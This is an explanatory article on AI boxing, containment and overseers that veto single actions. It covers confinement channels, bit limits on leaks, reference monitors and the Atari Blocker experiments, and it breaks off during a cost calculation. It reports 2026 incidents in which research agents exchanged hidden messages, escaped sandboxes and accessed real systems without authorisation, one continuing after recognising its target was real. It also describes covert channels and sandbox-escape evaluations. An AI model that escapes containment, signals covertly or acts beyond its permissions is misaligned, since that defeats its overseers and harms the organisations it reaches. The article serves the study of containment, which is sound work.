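# AI boxing, containment and overseers: how restricting an AI's actions relates to keeping it in a box

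## What are AI boxing, containment and an observing overseer?

AI boxing means isolating an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through a few narrow, chosen channels. A channel is any path by which the AI can affect or inform something outside itself, such as a text screen, a network cable or a file that somebody carries to another computer. A different proposal lets the AI act, but an overseer (a person or a program) sees each proposed action and allows, blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. Containment is the broader term for every measure outside the AI that limits what it can affect, whatever its goals are, though some authors use it as another name for boxing.

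Published definitions of boxing agree that it restricts an AI's contact with the outside world, but they describe the restriction slightly differently. The entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where people have long argued about AI risk, describes the AI as cut off from the world "save for limited communication with its human liaison". The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines boxing as constructing the AI's environment to minimise its interaction with the outside. "Minimise" is the more careful word because isolation is a matter of degree. An AI that nobody interacts with is useless, so every box worth building has at least one opening, and its designers must decide how narrow to make it.

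### The problem both proposals answer

A team that has built a capable AI but does not know whether its goals are safe would naturally test it before using it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities), predicts that prudent teams will do a lot of this testing. But if the system is at least as intelligent as a person, the test itself may be unsafe, because the team has to run the AI to test it.

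Good behaviour in the test is also weak evidence that an AI is safe. An AI that can tell it is being tested, and that has goals its makers would dislike, has a strong reason to behave well until the test is over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that developers cannot rely on watching behaviour, according to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom treats this as a new form of the principal-agent problem, in which a sponsor cannot be sure that an employee will carry out the sponsor's wishes. Here the developer is the sponsor and the AI is the employee.

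There can be reason to distrust an AI even if it doesn't have bad goals. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Such a program can be dangerous during training because it has not yet learned which actions do serious harm. Up to a point, an AI that does harm by mistake needs the same kind of safeguard as one that does it deliberately, something outside the AI that stops the damage without first working out its cause.

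Bostrom calls methods of this kind, which limit what an AI can do, capability control. The alternative, motivation selection, tries to shape what the AI wants so that it has no inclination to do harm. The EA Forum, following Bostrom, lists four types of capability control: boxing; incentive methods, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that the AI benefits from cooperating; stunting, which limits its abilities or its information; and tripwires, which are checks that shut the AI down when it shows a listed sign of trouble. The list has no separate entry for an overseer that can veto single actions. A tripwire is the closest match, but it ends the run, whereas an overseer can block one action and let the AI continue.

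Stuart Armstrong concedes in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that there would be little need for capability control if motivation selection worked perfectly. He adds that people probably already have a good idea of how to do capability control, so work on motivation would bring larger gains. Capability control may also only delay the problem. *Superintelligence 13* argues that a boxed or stunted AI does not do its full work, and somebody less careful may soon overtake it with an unrestricted one. The same summary allows that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or at least useful enough to help its makers reach a more stable position. There is less dispute about timing. John Danaher, writing about Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that either kind of method has to be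 in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to impose any limit afterwards.

### A short history

The oldest work covered here concerns ordinary software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. Engineers already knew how to stop such a program from accessing files that the customer had not opened to it, but the program might still do its job badly or pass the customer's data back to its owner. The customer can point to wrong output and ask for compensation, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the "confinement problem", and listed paths that the data might take and rules for closing them.

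Lampson remarked that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program" but a constraint that somebody places on it when it runs. Boxing an AI likewise changes its surroundings and leaves its goals untouched. Lampson's problem was narrower than that of boxing an AI, because he dealt with leaks but set aside the risk that the program would do its job badly. He saw no general technical remedy for that risk short of certifying the program. People who propose to box an AI worry about both problems, and a harmful answer that looks like a good one may well be worse than a leak.

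Twenty years later, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confining machines cleverer than people is "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use the results of such machines safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked at home with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Half a minute for the masters would be about a year for the prisoner, who over the years would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

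In Vinge's original story, the weak point is the machine's advice, the useful output that is the reason to build the box. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for a magazine, loses this point by replacing the advice with "a way to escape". The story is thin evidence, since it is a thought experiment about speed and doesn't say what the advice would be, but it does make clear that a patient keeper gains nothing by waiting. Vinge also objected to building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would leave it plainly inferior to unrestricted machines, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models. That objection applies to any safeguard that reduces performance, including boxes and overseers.

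Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested this doubt with a game in 2002. He was responding to the common suggestion that an AI could be kept in sealed hardware with a single link to its programmers, who could always refuse to let it out. In his AI-box experiment, one player acts as the boxed AI and the other as the gatekeeper, who talks to the AI and could release it. They converse by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, David McFadzean in July, and others later. Armstrong's paper reports three releases in five attempts. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right because there were few games and the players kept their conversations secret.

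In a 2009 talk, described in the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating AI inside simulated worlds that humans build and monitor. One condition was "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets people out of the simulation. Chalmers came to think that a perfectly leakproof world would be impossible, or at least pointless, because merely observing it lets information out, and an AI that had no effect on its makers would not interest them. Even so, he judged a simulated world safer for early systems than a physical body. Roman Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, recast the idea as the "AI confinement problem" and offered a protocol that might delay the harm. In IAI's *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy presents Lampson's old rules again under the term "containment".

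An oracle is an AI that may only answer questions, and around 2012 it became the standard example of a boxed AI. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which Armstrong wrote with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper gives two reasons to use one anyway. First, a well-designed physical box leaves persuasion as the only way out, which is an improvement even if persuasion is a serious threat. Second, people with opposed politics could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, even though they would never agree on the values of an AI that acts for itself. Bostrom's book, published two years later, classified boxing as one of several forms of capability control.

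In most of this literature, a human reads the output of a boxed AI. The 2017 work on human intervention started instead from a program that acts. In *Trial without Error*, a human sees the current situation and the program's proposed action at each step, and judges whether the action would be catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that this constant attention prevents mistakes but is prohibitively expensive, so they trained another program to imitate the human's decisions. The overseer could thus be software. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which shares two authors with that paper, looked for a form of human guidance that would suit any learning program, however it represents the world or learns from it. Like Lampson's confinement, such guidance does not depend on the program's inner workings. But the programs in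 this work were still learning and had no intention of misleading anyone, so success with them is better evidence about accidents than about deceit.

### Why the question is practical in 2026

When the AI under discussion was hypothetical, people could start by assuming it was isolated. By 2026, companies were using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands on real computers, for example to edit code, query databases and restart services. Much of an agent's value lies in that access, so isolating it makes it less useful, a drawback that didn't arise with a hypothetical oracle.

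In 2026, several AI agents gained access to the internet in a series of cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order to speed up two AI safety laws, which might include the development of a kill switch to turn off an AI in an emergency. A kill switch is also a form of containment, but it works only after somebody has noticed a problem, and AI systems often run on many machines at once, which makes a coordinated shutdown difficult. Anyone who deploys an agent still has to decide beforehand what it can access and who, if anyone, checks each of its actions.

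### One repair job, three arrangements

Suppose a company's billing software has started charging some customers twice, and the company asks an AI to fix it. The company could set up the work in any of three ways.

In version A, the AI works on a machine that has no network connection and holds a copy of the code and some invented invoices. When the AI finishes, it produces a patch file, which lists changes to the code. Only that file leaves the machine, and an engineer decides whether to install it.

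In version B the AI works on the live server, which holds the real invoices. It proposes a command, and an overseer sees it and allows, blocks or replaces it before anything runs. The AI sees the result and proposes the next command. A small repair might take a few dozen of these steps.

Version C does both. The AI works on the isolated machine, and an overseer sees every command it proposes there and sees the patch file before the file leaves the machine.

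A mistaken command in version A spoils a copy that the company can throw away, while in version B it may send out a few thousand wrong bills if the overseer lets it pass. But the fault may appear only under real traffic, in which case the AI in version A could spend a week on its invented invoices without seeing it. Bad goals and incompetence can lead to the same wrong bill, and the company can prefer one arrangement to another without knowing which of these it is dealing with.

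The example also shows how an overseer differs from a gatekeeper, since discussions of AI safety often call both "the human". The overseer in version B decides whether each command should run. It may be a program, and it doesn't need to talk to the AI. A gatekeeper does talk to the AI and can release it. In version A, the gatekeeper might be a manager who discusses the repair with the AI over a text screen and could be persuaded to plug in the network cable. That mistake would end the AI's isolation altogether, whereas an overseer's mistake lets through one bad action, though one can be enough to cause serious harm.

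Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI's player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape has not lost. The experiment may therefore be informative about people who can release an AI, but it does not measure how well anyone inspects what an AI produces, which is the overseer's whole job. One person can be both gatekeeper and overseer, and in a small company probably would be.

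Boxing and oversight have separate definitions, but it is hard to say whether they are fundamentally different ideas. In version A, the engineer who reads the patch judges a proposed change before it takes effect, much as an overseer does. Version B could also be described as a box with a single guarded opening that every command must pass through. The two versions still differ in how much the AI can do without approval. In version A it can run anything on its own machine unwatched, while in version B it needs the overseer's agreement even to list the files in a folder.

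## How does a box confine an AI, and where does it leak?

In version A of the repair job, disconnecting the AI's machine from the network is the easy part. The company also wants to learn from the run whether the fix works and whether the AI did anything on the machine that it shouldn't have, so the box has to protect the evidence on both questions as well as the outside world.

### What a container must provide

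*The AGI Containment Problem* sets out six requirements for a container, the paper's word for a box and the software around it. The AI must have no channels except the ones its makers intended. It must be unable to alter the logs, or it could control what the team reads. The team's checks must be reliable, so that the AI cannot pass by changing the score. Runs must be reproducible, because an odd event is hard to investigate if nobody can repeat it. (Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so reproducing a run means recording the random numbers too.) A reset must return the whole system to a known state, with nothing left over from the AI's last run. Tests must be isolated from one another, so that the AI in one cannot pass hints to the AI in the next.

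Test isolation and secure reset both failed at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, runs of its research models that should have worked alone began exchanging messages through a shared internal service. Some also reached the internet. In early July the runs' heavy use brought the service down, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The rebuild incidentally wiped the messages, but the people leading the repair did not know about the exchange. By 8 July the runs had set up a new message exchange. Over the next days they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company responded with more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring.

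Rebuilding the service removed the messages but didn't change the models. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Lampson's first condition for confinement was that a program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. He could take this for granted because most systems in 1973 made it easy to enforce. An AI in training can't meet the condition, because training retains something from each run. The team can go back to an earlier version of the AI, but doing so erases everything the AI has learned since, good and bad.

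### Air gaps, sandboxes and virtual machines

An air gap is a physical separation between a computer and every outside network. It blocks escape over a network, the route most people worry about, and a software flaw cannot reopen that route. But Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, consider it insufficient. An air gap does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware, which the AI might change in ways that outlast the run. In the repair job, an air-gapped AI could still falsify its test results, and the engineer might install the patch because of them. An air gap also does not block signals carried by the physical side effects of computing, such as changes in power use, or stop a person from carrying something across.

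An operating-system sandbox works within a single computer. A program needs the operating system's help for almost everything that matters outside its own memory, including opening files and sending data. The sandbox switches off most of these services for one program before any risky code runs, which blocks whole classes of action with little overhead. But the program still needs a few services to do its work, and a flaw in the code behind any of them may give it more access than intended. Software containers, which package a program with its own private view of the files, have the same weakness because all containers on a machine share the core of one operating system.

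A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, kept separate from the real one by features of the processor. If the AI takes over that operating system, it still controls only the simulated computer. The remaining openings are flaws in the virtualisation software and any hardware that the virtual machine shares with other programs. A first-hand account on Multicians, a site about the early operating system Multics, explains why sharing matters. A channel exists between two programs whenever what one does changes the result the other sees. For example, a program that sometimes has to wait because another is busy can learn something from the wait. Closing such channels takes extra bookkeeping, or fixed time slots that go to waste when a program doesn't need them.

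Large AI systems are hard to confine in any of these ways. They run on many machines that have to exchange data, and Babcock and colleagues expected most existing sandboxes to be unsuitable for that or to need considerable adaptation. They were especially worried about graphics chips, which do much of the computing, because the software that operates these chips is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware.

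The sandboxes that companies now use for AI agents avoid part of this difficulty by enclosing only the AI's actions. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that execute the actions a model requests. The model runs elsewhere. Such a sandbox is therefore closer to an overseer than the sealed hardware of the older discussions was.

### Layers

Babcock and colleagues looked up the security records of the major virtualisation and sandboxing products and found that every one they checked had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They concluded that developers could probably find and fix the flaws that are easy for people to find, but that nobody had reason to trust any single product against something cleverer than a person. They recommend defence in depth, which means nesting several different barriers so that the AI can reach an outer barrier only after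 breaking every barrier inside it.

Barriers around an AI are unlikely to fail independently. If their failures were independent, three barriers that each had a one in ten chance of failing would all fail together one time in a thousand. But two sandboxes of the same type tend to have similar limitations, so Babcock and colleagues advise combining techniques from different categories, such as a virtual machine and an air gap. A mistake in setting up the whole arrangement can also defeat several layers at once.

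Layered containment works better with alarms, because a failed escape attempt can then end the run. Otherwise, an AI could try any number of times and keep whatever progress it made. Babcock and colleagues would put the detection systems in the outer layers, where the AI would have more trouble finding and disabling them.

### How well sandboxes hold current models

In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios in which an AI agent tries to break out of a software container. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still isolated from real systems. The accompanying paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), notes that earlier surveys had catalogued over 200 weaknesses in container software, but that there was no systematic way to test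 whether AI agents could exploit them.

According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the most advanced models reliably escaped from containers that had common configuration mistakes. The largest models also succeeded at meaningful rates on scenarios of intermediate difficulty. None solved the hardest ones, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Each doubling of the computing budget raised success rates by roughly the same amount. The evaluators instructed the models to escape, so the results are evidence of ability but provide little evidence about whether a model would try unprompted.

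Every successful escape in these tests used an already disclosed flaw, so careful configuration and timely updates would in principle have stopped them all. About four months later, however, the OpenAI models in the July incident exploited previously unknown flaws. They had not been told to leave their sandboxes, although their assigned task was to attack software.

A sandbox may also be open to the internet from the start. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open. Anthropic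 found no deliberate attempt to escape. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model continued even after recognising that its target was real, while the most recent model stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but the earliest incident dated from April and nobody noticed until July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. It says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Both measures check that the existing barrier is in place rather than strengthen it, and a good share of ordinary failures probably come from barriers that were assumed to be in place but weren't.

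### Light, medium and heavy containment

A team that took every precaution would get little done, so Babcock and colleagues sort the measures into three grades by how much they hinder work. Light containment, which includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, has to be simple and convenient because its users may not believe they are building anything dangerous. It is mainly meant to prevent an escape before the team notices it has made a breakthrough, and it probably wouldn't hold a superintelligent AI.

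Medium containment raises costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude, so a responsible team that expects human-level AI might accept them. Examples are specialised hardware, preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, and real-time supervision from outside, which the team tests with drills. By including supervision, one of the standard works on boxing already counts a watcher as part of a box.

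Heavy containment means measures that a team has strong theoretical reason to believe an AI cannot get round. The team might run the whole AI as an encrypted computation, put the data centre somewhere very hard to reach, or limit the output to a few yes/no answers that a program shuffles before anyone reads them. Babcock and colleagues expect a team with competitors to fall behind if it works this way. They also warn that even moderately annoying measures can leave a box weaker than a more comfortable one, because a researcher may disable something essential to get past a limitation.

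The grades also apply to what the AI may learn. Books on psychology, manuals for its own software and facts about its researchers could help an AI plan an escape. A light measure is to filter such material out of its data, and a medium one is to let it interact only with a virtual world that holds few clues about the real one. Withholding information is more practical here than it usually is, because the researchers control everything the AI learns from. But an AI meant to learn what people value needs to know a lot about people, and that knowledge would also help it manipulate them. Withholding information does little to confine today's language models, because their makers train them on a large part of the public internet.

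### Three kinds of channel

Air gaps and sandboxes close paths that their designers know about. Lampson's note on confinement was mainly about paths that designers overlook, which it sorted into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for the service. The program's owner must receive a copy, and the program could hide some of the customer's data in the amount charged. Covert channels are paths that nobody built to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the whole computer.

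Total isolation would close them all, but Lampson called it "quite impractical". The program could make no calls on any other program, including the operating system, because even an innocent-looking request can leak information. He thought the number of channels in an operating system was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so a designer could list them and block each one. But he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A designer who can show that every listed channel is closed therefore still cannot show that the list is complete. More than fifty years later, OpenAI's models exchanged messages through a shared service that someone had failed to identify as a channel.

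Storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but closing covert channels greatly reduces performance, according to a 1975 assessment by Steven Lipner cited in *Confinement* (Hook, 2007), a set of university lecture slides. To hide its effect on the system's speed, a program may have to run slowly all the time or do pointless work. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson proposed the less demanding option of limiting how much information a covert channel can carry.

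Yampolskiy keeps two of the three kinds of channel in his AI confinement problem, legitimate and covert. In the IAI essay, he gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel and a cooling fan that an AI uses to signal in Morse code as an example of a covert one. He thinks it unlikely that anyone can confine an AI securely in the long term.

One of Lampson's rules, masking, does not work well for AI. It requires the caller, not the confined program, to decide everything that goes into a channel. Customers would therefore write their own bills, as Lampson noted they do in industrial purchasing, where the customer works out the price from the supplier's published terms and the supplier can refuse the order. A team cannot do the same with an AI's answers, because if it could work out the right answer in advance, it would not need the AI. It can read the answer before using it, or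 make it shorter, but the AI still determines the content.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a similar position in Lampson's own setting. If the customer can't calculate the bill and can only judge whether it looks plausible, the only guarantee left is that the amount leaked can't exceed the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages.

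### Counting the output

Such a limit is measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among n answers can carry at most log₂(n) bits, where log₂(n) is the power to which 2 must be raised to give n. A yes/no answer therefore carries at most one bit. Ten yes/no answers carry at most ten bits, which lets the AI send any one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages.

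The timing of an AI's yes-or-no answers can convey more information than the answers themselves. If the AI can choose any second within a minute to give each answer, it has 2 × 60 = 120 options, or about 6.9 bits per answer. Ten answers then carry about 69 bits. If a program releases every answer at a fixed time, ten answers carry only ten bits.

A written report can carry far more information. A report of 1,000 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, could be any of 10,000¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, which is about 13,300 bits. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, so the practical figure is lower. If about a hundred words would make sense at each point, the report carries around 6,600 bits. A covert channel of one bit per second would carry 86,400 bits in a day, about 13 times as much.

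| Output | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 |
| Ten yes/no answers | 1,024 | 10 |
| Ten yes/no answers, with the AI choosing the second within a minute | about 6 × 10²⁰ | 69 |
| A 1,000-word report, vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 13,300 at most |
| A covert channel of one bit per second, for a day | 2⁸⁶⁴⁰⁰ | 86,400 |

In one day the slow channel carries as much as six and a half reports, even on the most generous estimate of a report's content. Evaluators of secure computers once regarded covert channels below one bit per second as acceptable for most uses, which was reasonable for machines whose users were already sending each other documents. If a box's official output is only ten bits a day, a leak at that limit would carry 8,640 times as much. To keep the leak below ten bits a day, the designers would have to slow the covert channel to less than one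 bit every 2.4 hours.

Such a leak matters only if something outside receives it. For example, an AI that varies a fan's speed communicates nothing if the room is empty. The receiver does not have to be a human accomplice, and in OpenAI's incident it was other runs of the AI.

Such limits work well against bulk theft. If the company in the repair job had 10,000 real invoices in the box, each holding 200 bits of private data, copying that data out would take 23 days at one bit per second and more than five centuries at ten bits a day. Schroeder de Witt mainly argues that these limits work badly when the harm depends on a single fact, such as whether a particular person has a certain diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. Unlike an ordinary program that leaks, a strategic one can pick the most damaging fact. If the sender and receiver both already know which fact matters, the channel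 has to carry only a yes or a no.

According to Schroeder de Witt, limiting leakage therefore limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the two sides lack the shared understanding, or the remaining capacity is too small for even the most harmful fact. The argument applies most naturally to AI agents with similar training, which may well share expectations without having communicated. It is less worrying when an AI's only reader is an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. But even then a single bit can do harm, because the AI can falsely answer "yes" when the team asks whether the patch is safe to install.

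### Why a tighter box is less useful

The same count measures what the team gets out of the AI. In the repair job, a patch of 50 lines might contain 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits as a computer normally stores them. To restrict the AI further, the company could write eight possible fixes itself and let the AI choose one. The AI's output would shrink to three bits, and nobody would have to inspect unfamiliar code. But the AI could then help only if one of the eight fixes was right, in which case the engineers would already have done most of the work. Ten yes/no answers can likewise identify one fault from a list of 1,024, but only if the fault is on the list.

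A short answer also omits the reasons for it. An engineer can read a patch, test it and ask why a line changed, but an answer of just "fix number five" leaves little to examine except the fix. Longer output gives the AI more room to persuade its reader or hide something, but it also gives the reader more to check, so the most restricted output is not always the safest. It suits questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as the factors of a large number.

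Isolation from outside resources can also distort a test, even with no limit on output length. An AI that cannot look up documentation or install software may seem less able than it is. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what they can do. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI found that some of the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that this was not a sandbox escape, because it had intentionally allowed internet access.

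## How does an overseer restrict an AI by watching its actions?

An overseer can restrict an agent that stays connected to the outside world, as AISI's agents were. In version B of the repair job, the AI can propose any command, even one that would delete every invoice, but the proposal alone changes nothing.

### The loop

Saunders and colleagues described this arrangement in the notation of reinforcement learning, and their description is still about the simplest. At any moment the world is in some state, s. In the repair job, s would be everything on the server at that moment. Each step then goes as follows:

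1. The AI observes the state s and proposes an action a, such as a command.
2. The overseer sees both s and a, and judges whether doing a in s would be catastrophic.
3. If it would not, the overseer passes a on and it takes effect. If it would, the overseer sends a safe action, written a*, in its place.
4. The world moves to a new state, the AI sees the result, and the loop begins again.

The overseer has to see the state as well as the action because the same action can be harmless at one moment and harmful at another. Restarting the billing service on a quiet afternoon causes a few seconds of downtime, but restarting it halfway through the monthly run might charge some customers twice.

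Saunders and colleagues don't formally define "catastrophic". They leave that judgment to the human overseer, who blocks any action that would be unacceptable under any circumstances, even from a beginner. The overseer allows actions that are merely poor, since correcting every one would amount to doing the AI's job. For example, an AI learning to drive may go slowly, but the overseer blocks any action that would hit a pedestrian.

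The safe action can be very simple. In the games described below, the human could name one standard replacement in advance, or the program could discard the blocked action and make the AI choose again. Doing nothing is usually safe on a server but not in a moving car, where the overseer needs a safe alternative ready. *Kairos*, a system from 2026, can also hold back an action's effect and decide later. The overseer needs enough time to judge an action before it takes effect, so a human can't oversee tasks that are inherently fast.

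While the AI is still learning, the overseer also replaces the reward for a blocked action with a penalty, so that the AI learns to stop proposing it. The block prevents the harm whether or not the AI learns this.

### The reference monitor

The loop restricts an AI only if every action passes through it. Computer security researchers worked out what this requires long before anyone applied it to AI. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them might be malicious, and all of them could write programs. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. For the repair job, the list might let the AI read invoices and change the billing code but not delete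 either.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If the checks are switched off for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

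Anderson showed how a system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III, failed to meet the requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own part of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The requirements conflict here, because a monitor that covers more paths tends to be larger and so harder to verify.

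The rule that no action may escape the check is called complete mediation. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder extended it to start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are tempted to make exceptions. They were also wary of saving time by remembering an earlier approval. A button that lets a user "always allow" a certain command from an AI agent reuses an earlier approval in this way, and it is safe only while the reasons for that approval still hold.

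Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as an impenetrable wall around each valuable object, with one door and a guard, who is useless without the wall. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this to AI agents. It treats mediation as complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and relies on isolation to ensure that. If the AI in version B also had a second, unwatched login to the server, an engineer could judge every command on the screen correctly and still not be overseeing the AI, because it could act through the other login.

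The monitor also has to be outside the AI. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that treats AI agents as operating systems, a rule in the AI's instructions, such as "never delete invoices", cannot serve as a reference monitor. The model receives the rule in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, and that text can override the rule.

Few overseers of AI meet Anderson's standard. Human overseers get tired and go home, so "always invoked" is hard to achieve with people alone. A small neural network can run continuously, but nobody can test it on every situation it might face. The standard is still useful for identifying which of the three properties a given overseer lacks.

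### Three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could learn a task by trial and error without causing a single catastrophe. They used three Atari video games, which were common test beds for reinforcement learning at the time. Losing a video game does no real harm, so they chose certain outcomes in the games to count as catastrophes.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with oversight |
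|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Each experiment began with about four and a half hours of human oversight. Two of the researchers watched a new learning program play a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic move. The computer recorded each situation, the proposed move and whether they blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and used these records to train a small image-recognition network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions. Finally, the Blocker took over from them and oversaw the game at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

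The Blocker gives each proposed move a score and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is far worse than blocking a harmless move, so the researchers suggest starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raising it until the program is free enough to learn the game.

Without oversight, the learning programs caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the human and Blocker together prevented all of them, and the programs still learned to play well. The researchers saw no sign that constant blocking made the games harder to learn, which they had thought might happen because the same move would sometimes have a different effect.

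The Pong Blocker also worked on learning programs it had not been trained on. One of them had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time. This is weak evidence that a Blocker could restrain an AI with bad goals, because the forbidden zone in Pong is just a strip along one edge of the screen, which made it easy to tell which actions to block.

Road Runner was harder because its player can die in more varied ways. Oversight cut the death rate by a factor of 50, but this was still well short of the aim. One death per 10,000 frames means about a thousand deaths in ten million frames, and these programs train for longer than that. An early version of the Blocker failed when the agent began behaving in ways that the Blocker's training examples didn't cover. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames,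 then trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

Twenty minutes of corrections led to a twentyfold improvement, so a learned overseer can evidently be very sensitive to mistakes by the person it imitates. It also needs new examples as the AI's behavior changes, and Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of oversight when that happens.

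### Why penalties alone never reached zero

It might seem simpler to punish catastrophes severely and let the program learn to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues tested this too. After an initial period of human blocking, the program received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped it from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was bigger than anything the program could gain in a whole game, so a catastrophe was never worth its price. (In Space Invaders, the training method capped every reward and penalty at one point, which makes the comparison weaker there.)

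These programs caused far fewer catastrophes than programs with no oversight, but the rate levelled off above zero. A program that learns only from consequences has to try a harmful action, or one like it, before it can learn to avoid it, so some early accidents are unavoidable with this method. But this doesn't explain why a program kept causing catastrophes after it had been penalized for them many times.

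The researchers attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Once a program has learned to avoid a danger, its training consists entirely of other situations, which gradually overwrite what it learned about the danger. Eventually it takes the harmful action again, is penalized, and relearns to avoid it.

To test this explanation, they counted how often a trained Pong program still attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was there to stop it. It made 0.012 attempts per game, or roughly one every 80 games. Removing the randomness from the program's choices did not lower the rate. Switching off further learning cut it to 0.003, and doing both brought it to zero. While learning continued, the program's probability of choosing the catastrophic move swung between one in a billion and three in ten, long after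 it had mastered the game.

An overseer therefore has to keep watching a program that keeps learning, even after the program seems safe. Language-model agents generally don't update themselves after each command, so this argument probably applies more to their training than to their everyday use.

### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a Blocker with a short formula:

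C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time, t is the average time a person takes to judge one observation, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. The factor ρ (rho) is the number of observations the person has to look at for each catastrophic one.

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Their product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. N was small because the catastrophe was easy to recognise, and ρ was small because an untrained agent makes mistakes very often.

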